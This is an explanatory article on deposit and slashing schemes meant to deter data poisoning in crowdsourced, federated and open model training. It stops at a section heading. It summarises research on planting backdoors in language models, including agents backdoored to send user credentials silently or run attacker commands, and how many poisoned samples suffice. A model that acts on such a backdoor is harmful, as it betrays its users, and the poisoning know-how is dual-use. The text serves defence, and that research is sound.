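# Deposits and Slashing as a Defence Against Data Poisoning in Crowdsourced and Federated Training

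## How outsiders help train models, and how they can poison them

An AI model learns its behaviour from examples. The organisation that trains it often gets some of those examples, or some of the computing work, from people it does not employ and may know nothing about. A malicious outsider can send material that makes the model worse or plants hidden behaviour in it. Researchers call this poisoning. One proposed defence, borrowed from blockchains, requires each contributor to lock up money as a deposit before taking part. Contributors lose some or all of the deposit if their contribution proves harmful, a penalty called slashing.

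A contributor is anyone outside the organising team who supplies training data, changes to the model, or generated answers to a shared training run. How much harm a contributor can do depends on what the organisers accept and how they combine it.

### Three ways for outsiders to take part

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous general collection, mostly taken from the public web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Crowdsourced material often enters at this later stage. For HH-RLHF, a typical dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, crowdworkers chatted with a language model and recorded which of two replies they preferred at each turn. Developers then train a model to give the kind of reply people preferred.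 Others can reuse the data years later. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used HH-RLHF at two stages of training their own models. False ratings can do damage just as false text can, and the paper cites earlier attacks that poisoned models through ratings.

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays where it is. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed it at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. The text people type on their phones is good for training a keyboard to suggest the next word, but it is private and there is a lot of it. So the server sends the model to the phones instead of collecting the text. One round of their method, federated averaging, works as follows.

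1. The server picks a number of phones and sends each a copy of the current model.
2. Each phone trains its copy for a while on its own data.
3. Each phone sends back the result, a new set of values for the model's parameters (the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine what the model does).
4. The server averages what it receives, with more weight for phones that trained on more examples, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

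In symbols, with m phones in the round:

w′ = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ) / n

Here w₁ stands for the parameters the first phone returns, n₁ for the number of examples it trained on, n for the total number of examples across all m phones, and w′ for the new shared model. Because each phone does a lot of training before it reports, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than a method that synchronises after every training step. The server never receives the examples, which protects the phone's owner but also prevents anyone running the server from inspecting the data behind a suspicious result. In the basic version, the server also relies on the phone to report n₁.

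Permissionless training lets anyone join without approval or identification. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that strangers trained together over ordinary internet connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each participant needed at least eight high-end NVIDIA B200 processors. In each round, a participant trained its copy of the model for about 20 minutes on assigned data, compressed the resulting change by a factor of more than 146, and uploaded it. A validator, a participant whose job is to score the others, selected up to 20 of these changes. Everyone then downloaded the selected changes, averaged them with equal weights, and applied the result to their own copy, so that all copies stayed identical.

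At least 70 different participants took part over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in each round and the validator selected 16.9. Each selected participant therefore had about 6% of the influence over the model's next update, a far larger share than one phone has when thousands take part.

A second run of this kind used cheaper machines. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days with 330 contributor machines, most of them consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Each participant held only one slice of the model's layers and passed intermediate results on to the next, so outsiders handled the calculation itself as well as the updates. A central gatekeeper program admitted newcomers and verified the software package they were running.

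### What an attacker may want, and what an attacker may send

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how fast that happens. They pretrained language models on text of which they had corrupted a share ε, and compared each with a matching model trained on clean text. Their yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

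Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

The constant C and the exponent a both varied with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues also proved that in a smooth, well-behaved learning problem the exponent should generally be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare examples that account for much of what the model learns. Whatever the exponent, this kind of damage depends on the share of bad data, so more honest contributions reduce it. It is also comparatively easy to notice, because the model does worse on any decent validation set, the data that organisers hold back from training to measure quality.

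Targeted poisoning skews a model's answers on one subject without affecting its general quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) wrote short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then tested which of the two names the trained models favoured.

A backdoor is a still narrower attack, in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into agents, which are models that carry out actions such as running commands on a computer. The agents worked normally while the system date was before 2026. Once it reached 2026, they did the same work but also sent off the user's credentials without mentioning it in their replies. The attack success rate, the share of test cases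 in which a poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, was at least 99.6%. The attacker in that scenario publishes the model and controls all of its training, so the figure shows how effective a backdoor can be but doesn't indicate what an outside contributor would achieve.

Ordinary quality tests do not reveal backdoors. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues pretrained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model of the same size.

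Attackers also differ in what they submit. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies bad examples, and training then runs as normal. In model poisoning, which is possible wherever outsiders send updates, the attacker manipulates the update directly. To see why this matters, suppose ten participants each propose a change to one parameter and the server takes the plain average. Nine honest participants propose +0.10. The table shows the outcome for different behaviour by the tenth.

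| What the tenth participant does | Its proposed change | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Trains honestly | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Follows the procedure, but on bad data | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Makes up a large update | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| Makes up a larger one | −1.90 | −0.10 |

Suppose an organiser averages updates from ten participants, and nine of them submit +0.10. If the tenth actually trains on bad data, its update will tend to be of ordinary size, such as −0.10, and the average will still be +0.08. But an attacker can make up an update of any size, and a plain average doesn't limit how much one entry contributes. An update of −0.90 cancels the other nine, and −1.90 brings the average to −0.10, a full step in the wrong direction. Organisers can reduce the damage by limiting outsized updates, as Lidin and colleagues did by scaling each submission relative to the median size. If the −0.90 is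 reduced to the size of the others, it becomes −0.10 and the average returns to +0.08. The attacker can still repeat this small push every round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2018) described the first backdoor attack on federated learning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They found that averaging cancelled most of an ordinary poisoned update, and the shared model soon forgot the rest. When they enlarged the update to survive the averaging, it installed the backdoor in a single round.

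*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats a slower campaign, in which several malicious participants send poisoned updates over many rounds, as more realistic in working systems than a one-time attack. A lone attacker's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it, and they also have to send more poison, which makes detection easier.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

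*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Until recently, researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, often 0.1%. That assumption made large models look fairly safe, because 0.1% of a modern training set is more text than an outsider could practically place.

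The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size. They repeated every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

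Souly and colleagues planted a harmless behaviour, in which the model should produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without further training. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

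No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish when given the trigger, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, but this twentyfold difference hardly affected the result. The backdoor also tended to appear after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them.

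Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned samples again determined whether the attack worked. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. It is not settled why dilution does so little, but Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned material, since attacks needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch.

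The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the study adds that earlier work had found it harder to poison a model into writing insecure code or bypassing its safety training than into writing gibberish.

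Work from 2026 supports the principle but qualifies the number. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The success of the credential-stealing backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples and had no consistent relation to their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the 90% threshold for attack success, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the boundary. Four runs on the same mix of data, differing only in their random starting point, had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

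In their pretraining experiments, Hu and colleagues attempted a harder task than producing gibberish. The backdoor had to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine, and it had to survive three stages of clean post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. The backdoor survived in their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. It fired on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and on 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters, counting a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. With the rare characters and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish, the rate dropped to 1.4% in a single training run. Another single run with twenty times as many documents gave 0.8%, so figures this low are mostly noise.

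So "near-constant" means constant as the amount of clean data grows, for one behaviour and one way of planting it. The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for every attack, so later arguments about deposits should not rest on it. For open training, the more important finding is that a large crowd of honest contributors does not dilute a backdoor the way it dilutes general damage.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to install a backdoor. When they mixed the same examples with clean ones of the same task and format, the models reliably learned the backdoor. The clean examples made it clear that the trigger was the feature of the poisoned examples that went with the bad behaviour. Anyone who judges each contribution by itself can therefore underestimate what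 a model will learn from the whole collection.

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. With the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens with their company comparisons, which shifted the preferences of their largest model, of 1.3 billion parameters, by 19 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that shift to 2.6 points, and larger models kept proportionally less of the effect than smaller ones. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues taught a fixed response to a trigger, while Graf and colleagues taught a general preference. Both studies used models that are small by current standards, so neither settles the question for the models most people use.

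Anthropic points out that getting chosen material into a training set at all is harder for attackers than producing enough of it, so the number of documents was perhaps never the main obstacle. Graf and colleagues estimated how often attackers could do this through comments on public web pages. In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The researchers inserted test comments into stored copies of such pages. Of these comments, 71.9% survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters of a well-known open dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the final set would have to try close to 200,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

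A contributor to a crowdsourced dataset or an open training run has a much more direct route into the training data, because the organisers have asked for the material. Souly and colleagues note that companies gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors and that an attacker might become one, though they add that this route has been studied less than the open web. The deposit applies at this point of entry, before any material reaches the model.

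### Deposits, slashing, smart contracts and validators

A deposit, or stake, is money or digital tokens that a participant locks up before acting and gets back if the action passes the system's check. Even honest contributors bear a cost, because they cannot spend the deposit while it is locked.

Slashing means taking some or all of a deposit as a penalty, usually by an automatic rule. It comes from proof-of-stake blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. Under proof of stake, participants must lock up some of the chain's currency before they can propose and confirm new entries. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed such a penalty in 2014 in a design named Slasher. Ethereum now slashes participants who, for example, sign two conflicting versions of the same entry. Any computer can check the two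 signatures, which prove the violation. A harmful training contribution seldom leaves evidence of that kind, but training networks have begun to adopt slashing anyway. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a network with several grades of slashing in its code. The slashing code has passed its developers' unit tests but has not yet been tested against hostile participants on a public network.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. Contributors do not have to trust the organisers to return a deposit, because the program returns it when the stated condition holds. The program can act only on information that someone has put on the blockchain. It can compare two signatures, but training or testing a large model there would be far too expensive, so the judgement of whether a contribution is good has to come from outside.

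In a training network, a validator is a participant who scores other people's contributions and so decides who gets paid, rejected or slashed. (On a proof-of-stake blockchain, a validator is a participant who confirms entries and whose own deposit is at risk.) Payment often depends directly on the score. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a network in which validators continually measure each participant's work and the system pays out tokens in proportion. The validator in the Covenant-72B run measured the model's prediction error before and after applying a submitted change, using small batches of text and checking only some of the participants each round. It also gave a negative score to anyone whose change improved the model more on random data than on the data assigned to them, which suggested that they had copied another participant's work.

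## Why a deposit is proposed, and how it works for submitted data

A fine or lawsuit works only if someone can identify the offender and reach their money. In an open training run, a contributor may be known only by a blockchain account. If the organisers later discover that the account sent poisoned data, its owner can abandon it and open another. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, a Microsoft Research design for crowdsourced training, point out that a smart contract cannot force anyone to pay a fine. It can only keep money it already holds, so their penalties depend on a deposit paid with each contribution.

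Proponents also expect deposits to make it more expensive to use Sybil identities, which are accounts one person opens to pose as many people. If accounts are free, an attacker loses almost nothing when one is banned, and limiting each account's influence does little to stop someone who has many. When every contribution needs its own deposit, an attacker who wants to send a hundred contributions has to lock up a hundred deposits, however many accounts they use.

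Forfeited deposits can then pay the people who correct errors. Organisers of ordinary crowdsourcing constantly have to deal with spammers, who send careless or nonsensical answers and still collect their pay. Under Harris and Waggoner's rules, spammers can lose money, and honest contributors can earn it by finding bad data. These incentives mattered to Harris and Waggoner because they wanted a free public model that would keep improving without a company to employ reviewers.

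### Bonds and deterrence in economics

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, treated an offence as a choice like any other. People commit one if they expect more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Suppose an offence brings an income Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is equivalent to losing an amount of money f. The expected utility of the offence is:

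EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

U(Y) is how much the offender values an income of Y. Raising p or f makes the offence less attractive. To someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a fine of 2,000 with a 5% chance of conviction deters as well as a fine of 200 with a 50% chance. The larger fine costs society less, because catching more offenders takes more police and courts, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker concluded that, if offenders were indifferent to risk, society would do best with a very small chance of conviction and a very large fine.

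Deposits are appealing partly because raising them only means changing a number in a program, whereas checking every contribution thoroughly is expensive. But Becker argued that people who enjoy risk respond more to a change in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage change in its size, and estimates he cited for seven major felonies in the United States generally showed that pattern. If people who poison models are similar, a deposit ten times as large will not make up for a detector that catches a tenth as many of them.

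In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) applied the approach to officials who might take bribes. One of their remedies was a bond, which the official pays on taking the job and loses if caught. In *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, Akerlof and Katz (1989) used a version of the same model to work out how large a bond would stop an employee from shirking. The bond must be at least the gain from shirking divided by the probability of being caught. If an hour of idleness is worth $10 to the employee, and the employer has a 1% chance of detecting it, the bond must be at least $1,000.

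Akerlof and Katz also showed why later rewards are a poor substitute for money paid in advance. An employer can underpay people at first and overpay them later, so that those with long service have a lot to lose. But if the job pays no more over a career than employees could earn elsewhere, new ones lose nothing by being dismissed, so they shirk until they have built up enough to lose. A reputation score for contributors has the same weakness, because a new account has no reputation to forfeit and an attacker can always open another one.

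Some businesses already use bonds of this kind. The contractors who built San Francisco's BART subway, for example, had to post a performance bond of 100% (Rasmusen, 2005, *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*). Contractors can usually get such a bond from a surety company, which charges about 0.6% of the bond's value a year and will typically cover five to twenty times the contractor's net worth. A surety company has to know whose work it is guaranteeing, so an anonymous contributor can't easily use one and has to lock up the full amount.

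Employers, however, rarely ask their staff for bonds. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, found this odd, because the simplest model predicts large bonds and almost no monitoring. American companies were spending about $12 billion a year on security, and some 7% of private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Employees may not have the cash for a large bond, but companies could still take a smaller one. Dickens and colleagues thought the most plausible explanations were legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale.

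They also considered that an employer might be tempted to accuse an honest worker of shirking and keep the bond. Dickens and colleagues argue that sending forfeited bonds to someone else isn't enough, because an employer who could have a worker's bond paid to the Red Cross could still use that threat to demand longer hours or lower pay. In a training network, a smart contract seems useful because it holds the deposits and prevents the organisers from simply pocketing them, but whoever judges the contributions has similar power over contributors, even without touching the deposits.

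### How large the deposit has to be

The same reasoning gives a condition for training data. Let R be the reward for an accepted contribution, S the deposit, and p the probability that the system detects a poisoned contribution in time to take the deposit. Let G be the outside gain, meaning what the attacker gets from a successful poisoning apart from the platform's rewards. For example, a competitor might pay for the damage, or the attacker might use a backdoor to steal something. Assume for now that the attacker keeps G even if caught, because the poison has already affected the model by then.

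An honest contributor earns R. An attacker who escapes detection earns R + G and gets the deposit back. An attacker who is caught keeps G but loses S and receives no reward. On average, then, poisoning brings in:

(1 − p)(R + G) + p(G − S) = R + G − p(S + R)

This is less than the honest contributor's R when:

p(S + R) > G

To deter an attack, the chance of being caught multiplied by everything the attacker would lose must exceed the outside gain. Dickens and colleagues give nearly the same condition for an employee, who loses both the bond and the wage when caught.

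Solving for the deposit gives S > G/p − R. With an outside gain of 1,000 and a reward of 10, the deposit must exceed 1,990 if the system catches half of all poisoned contributions, and 19,990 if it catches one in twenty. The table adds two more detection rates and a column for the case in which detection also stops the poison from working. An attacker who is caught then loses G as well, so the condition becomes p(S + R + G) > G.

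| Probability of detection | Deposit needed if the attacker keeps G | Deposit needed if detection also prevents G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,101 | 101 |
| 0.5 | 1,990 | 990 |
| 0.05 | 19,990 | 18,990 |
| 0.01 | 99,990 | 98,990 |

Preventing the gain makes a large difference when detection is good. At a detection rate of 1%, it makes very little difference, because most attackers go undetected.

The formula assumes the attacker would otherwise have contributed honestly and earned R. An attacker who would otherwise not have contributed compares poisoning with earning nothing, so the required deposit rises slightly, to 2,010 at p = 0.5 and 20,190 at p = 0.05. The formula also leaves out contributors' other costs, such as producing data and paying blockchain fees.

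Proponents can point out that an attacker who needs many contributions must risk many deposits. Suppose the gain of 1,000 requires 100 poisoned examples, each with its own deposit and a 5% chance of detection. The attacker can expect to lose five deposits and five rewards, so the condition becomes 5(S + 10) > 1,000, and a deposit of just over 190 is enough to deter the attack. The attacker must lock up about 19,000, while an honest person who sends one example needs only about 190. Deposits therefore suit crowdsourced data well, since Souly and colleagues needed many poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. Spreading the risk over many deposits does not help where one contribution is enough, as with the enlarged model update of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

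The organisers choose S but not p or G, and they may not know either value. They also can't raise S without limit, because honest contributors have to lock up the same amount.

### A bounty with a secret test set

Harris and Waggoner designed their system for small models that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can use the model for free or submit a labelled example, such as a film review marked positive or negative, and the smart contract then updates the model. Storage on Ethereum is so expensive that uploading MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, would have cost about $65,000 in May 2019. One of their test models was therefore a perceptron, a simple model that gives each feature of the input a weight and chooses between two answers based on the total. It classified reviews by which of 100 common words they contained, and adding a review cost 19 to 26 cents.

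They proposed three ways to motivate contributors. One offers only points and badges, in the spirit of Wikipedia. The other two require deposits. In the bounty scheme, a sponsor such as a university or company supplies prize money and a test set:

1. The sponsor pays a bounty into the smart contract and specifies a loss function, which measures how badly the model performs on a scale from 0 to 1.
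2. The sponsor divides a secret test set into 100 parts and publishes a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data.
3. The contract picks ten of the parts at random, and the sponsor has to reveal them. If they don't match their hashes, the process stops and the bounty stays locked in the contract.
4. Participants take turns. Each deposits one unit of currency and submits data, and the contract updates the model.
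5. At the end, the sponsor reveals the other 90 parts. The contract checks them against their hashes and uses them to calculate the loss after each contribution.
6. Each participant gets back the deposit plus the previous loss minus the new loss.

If the loss starts at 0.40 and three participants change it to 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30, the payments are as follows.

| Participant | Loss before | Loss after | Gain or penalty | Returned from a deposit of 1 |
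|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1.20 |

The second participant's penalty helps pay the third, who repaired the damage. The three amounts add up to 0.10, which is the model's total improvement and all the contract needs to pay from the bounty.

For a larger bounty, the contract repeats the calculation once per unit, and participants drop out when they no longer have a full unit to stake. With a bounty of 10, the second participant drops out after the first round. From then on the contract compares the third participant's model with the first participant's, so the third gains only 0.05 per round. After ten rounds the first participant has gained 0.50 and the third 0.65, while the second has lost 0.15. Rewards therefore grow with the bounty, but nobody can lose more than their deposit of one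 unit. That potential loss is enough to make careless data unprofitable, but it would hardly matter to an attacker who stands to gain 1,000 from outside the scheme.

Several rules guard against a dishonest sponsor. A sponsor could prepare a test set full of wrong labels, join under another name with matching data, and collect the deposits of honest participants whose correct data seemed to make the model worse. Revealing a random tenth of the test set in advance gives participants a chance to notice the wrong labels. The contract also never returns the unspent part of the bounty (9 of 10 units in the example), because a sponsor could otherwise gain by choosing a test set on which nobody could improve the model. Harris and Waggoner conclude that only sponsors who value the finished model at more than the whole bounty have a reason to take part.

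This design is strong against data that makes the model worse in general, because participants don't see most of the test set until the end and the penalty depends directly on the measured damage. It offers little protection against backdoors, which ordinary quality tests do not reveal. Someone who mixes a few backdoor examples into a good contribution will get the deposit back with a profit, unless the sponsor's test set happens to contain the trigger. For this kind of attack, p in the condition above is close to zero.

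### Deposit, refund and take

Many projects have no sponsor to provide a bounty and a trusted test set. For these, Harris and Waggoner proposed a scheme called "deposit, refund, and take", in which the model's own predictions determine who gets the money.

1. The organisers start with a model that already classifies most examples correctly.
2. A contributor submits an example and a label together with a deposit. The contract stores the example and updates the model.
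3. After a waiting time, for which the paper suggests at least a week, the contributor can ask for a refund. The contract runs the current model on the example. If the prediction matches the submitted label, it returns the whole deposit and records one verified contribution for that account.
4. If the prediction does not match, other contributors can report the example and take shares of the deposit. They must already have at least one verified contribution of their own.

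The waiting time gives other people a chance to correct mistakes. Anyone who disagrees with a label can submit the same example with a different label, which pushes the model's prediction the other way. Harris and Waggoner compare this to Wikipedia, where readers usually correct bad edits to popular articles quickly.

A reporter's share depends on past work:

share = deposit × (reporter's verified contributions / everyone's verified contributions)

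If the deposit is 50 and the reporter made 30 of the 100 verified contributions, the reporter's share is 15. This rule makes it difficult for attackers to recover their own deposits by reporting themselves from a second account. If that account made 5 of the 100 verified contributions, it recovers only 2.50, and it must first have submitted five examples that passed verification. After a longer wait, the model's creator can claim whatever remains of the deposit, and later anyone can.

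Harris and Waggoner also vary the size of the deposit. They set it in inverse proportion to the time since the last update, so a submission six minutes after the previous one requires ten times the deposit of one made an hour after. This discourages bursts of bad data and keeps the model from changing too abruptly for the people who use it.

They simulated the scheme with film reviews. They first trained a perceptron with 1,000 word features on 8% of the training data, then had two contributors, one honest and one malicious, submit the rest. The malicious contributor was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits but submitted only about one sixth as often. The model kept its accuracy and the honest contributor made a profit.

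Each of the two contributors represented a whole group, so roughly one submission in seven was hostile. This is a reasonable representation of a popular project with some vandals, but it is of little use for judging a project with few honest contributors, or an attacker prepared to submit as often as everyone else combined. Harris and Waggoner concede that a "wealthy and determined agent" can corrupt the model, but argue that deposits and transaction fees would make this expensive and that users could go back to an earlier version.

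### A model as judge of its own training data

The scheme is partly circular because the model's predictions determine which contributions count as good, but those contributions have already changed the model. Suppose a simple model gives whatever label it has seen most often for an input, and it has seen one film review labelled "positive" ten times. An attacker submits the review eleven times as "negative", each with a deposit, and the model's answer changes to "negative". If nobody responds before the waiting time ends, the attacker gets all eleven deposits back and is credited with eleven verified contributions. If honest contributors add two more "positive" labels in time, the answer changes back and the attacker stands to lose all eleven deposits. If the attacker then adds two more "negative" labels, the answer changes again and the honest contributors stand to lose their deposits.

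Harris and Waggoner suggest rejecting excessive duplicates, which would stop such a crude attack. But real models generalise from many different examples, so varied examples can push them in the same way. The attacker loses the deposit only if the attack fails, so p in the deterrence condition is the chance that honest contributors will outweigh the attacker before the refund is due. That chance drops as the attacker spends more, but the simple formula treats it as fixed.

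Raising the deposit after each update does not solve this problem. It makes a burst of poisoned data expensive, but it also makes it expensive to correct the model straight afterwards. An attacker with a strong motive may be willing to pay when volunteers are not.

A backdoor shows the circularity most clearly. Suppose an attacker submits examples that contain a trigger, labelled with the outputs they want from the model. If the model learns the backdoor, its predictions for those examples match the attacker's labels, so the contract refunds every deposit. Nobody can report the examples either, because the rules allow that only when the prediction and label differ. The examples are public, so an alert contributor could still notice them and submit corrections during the waiting time. The protection would then depend on that person's attention, and they would have to put down deposits of their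 own.

The refund rule can also encourage people to submit only data that the model already classifies correctly. Such data will probably still qualify for a refund a week later, while correct but unfamiliar data may not. Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that this could bias the model towards familiar data, and they leave it to the designer to choose a suitable model and limit similar submissions. Transaction fees also discourage the practice a little.

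In *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris (2020) warned that if the scheme's settings are badly chosen, honest participants could lose their deposits and the model could become inaccurate. He simulated three kinds of simple model on three tasks: identifying fake news, telling running from cycling in fitness-tracker data, and judging film reviews. Each model started with 10% of the training data, and two agents submitted the rest.

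| Setting | Honest agent | Malicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average maximum deposit | 50 | 100 |
| Average time between submissions | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Share of wrong labels | 0.01% | 100% |

The agents could claim refunds or report bad data after one day, and after nine days either could take whatever was left of a deposit. The honest agent monitored the model's accuracy on a test set. It always submitted when accuracy was 85% or higher and became less likely to submit as accuracy fell, with a 75% chance at 60% accuracy. It also waited whenever the deposit was too high, while the malicious agent could afford to submit sooner after an update.

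In all nine combinations of model and task, the honest agent made a profit and the malicious one lost money. On the film reviews, the malicious agent lost most or all of its balance. Most of the models stayed accurate, but the perceptron's accuracy on the fitness data fell sharply several times before it recovered. Harris suggests this happened because a perceptron changes only when its prediction is wrong, so correct examples that it already classifies correctly don't strengthen it against later bad ones. The other two kinds of model learn from every example.

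The circularity appeared in these simulations as well. When the malicious agent corrupted the model, it could report some of the honest agent's correct examples as bad and take part of the deposits. It couldn't take most of the money straight away, because its few verified contributions entitled it to only a small share. The honest agent's longer record limited the loss even when the model's predictions were wrong. That protection would weaken against an attacker who had first built up a record with good data, which the simulated attacker never tried to do.

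The simulations also did not test deterrence as Becker understood it. The malicious agent had no outside gain to weigh against its losses, and it kept submitting wrong labels no matter how much money it lost. The results indicate that crude vandalism loses money when honest contributors are six times as active, but they can't show whether a given deposit would deter an attacker. Harris gave both agents the same starting balance and left for future work how much honest contributors would have to spend to stop a much richer opponent.

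### Judging data by its effect on accuracy

A system can avoid the circularity by using something other than the current model's prediction to decide each case. In some federated learning designs, participants vote on one another's updates. Kader, Kang and Seneviratne (2024), in *Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism*, kept the deposit for submitted data but based the decision on a fixed collection of labelled websites, which they call the base dataset.

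Contributors send in websites that they have labelled as spam or legitimate, with a stake. An oracle, a service outside the blockchain that reports results to the smart contract, trains the model on the base dataset plus the new data. It measures accuracy on the base dataset before and after. The relative change is the contribution's weight:

weight = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / old accuracy

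If the weight is positive, the contributor gets back the stake plus the weight times the stake, and the new data joins the training set. If it is negative, the contributor loses the whole stake and the system rejects the data. For example, if someone stakes 100 and raises accuracy from 83% to 84%, the weight is about 0.012 and they receive 101.20. If accuracy had fallen by one point instead, they would have lost all 100, which is what 83 such improvements would earn. Kader and colleagues accept that well-intentioned contributors will sometimes lose their stakes, and count on forfeited money to help fund the rewards.

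Other rules address abuse of the rewards. Each data point that someone has already submitted reduces the weight by 10%, and the system further divides the reward for a website that keeps reappearing. A cap on stakes, tied to the amount in the contract, prevents one contributor from draining the contract with a single large reward.

To get a refund, an attacker must now improve results on data they do not control, rather than just change the model's prediction for the submitted example. But the measurement has a weakness because the model also trains on the base dataset. Accuracy there partly reflects how well the model fits examples it has already seen, and a contribution that helps with new kinds of spam may not raise it. As with the bounty scheme, an attacker could also hide a backdoor in data that improves overall accuracy.

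Kader and colleagues tested the system by simulating 50 rounds of submissions, using a public dataset of phishing websites and a base model that was about 83% accurate. Honest contributors' balances grew and the model improved. The set-up made this outcome likely, because the researchers required the honest contributors' sample to perform better than the base dataset and flipped the labels in the malicious sample to guarantee poor data. The simulation therefore confirms that the payment rules work as intended when good and bad data are easy to tell apart, but it did not include an attacker who tries to make bad data look good. The researchers acknowledge that real users may behave differently and that they have not solved collusion between contributors. They leave the effect of different stake sizes to future work.

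## Deposits with voting in federated learning

The organisers of federated learning never see the contributors' data, so they can't test each batch by retraining a model on it, the method Kader and colleagues used for labelled websites. The fullest proposal for using deposits in this setting is *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Participants test the combined updates on their private data and vote on whether to accept them. Both those who send updates and those who vote put down deposits.

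A journal version followed in 2024. FLock.io, a company that runs a blockchain platform for training AI models, partly funded the work, and one of the authors worked there. The design takes the idea of deposits from proof of stake and the idea of voting from The Resistance, a board game in which a loyal majority tries to vote out a minority of hidden spies.

### One round of training

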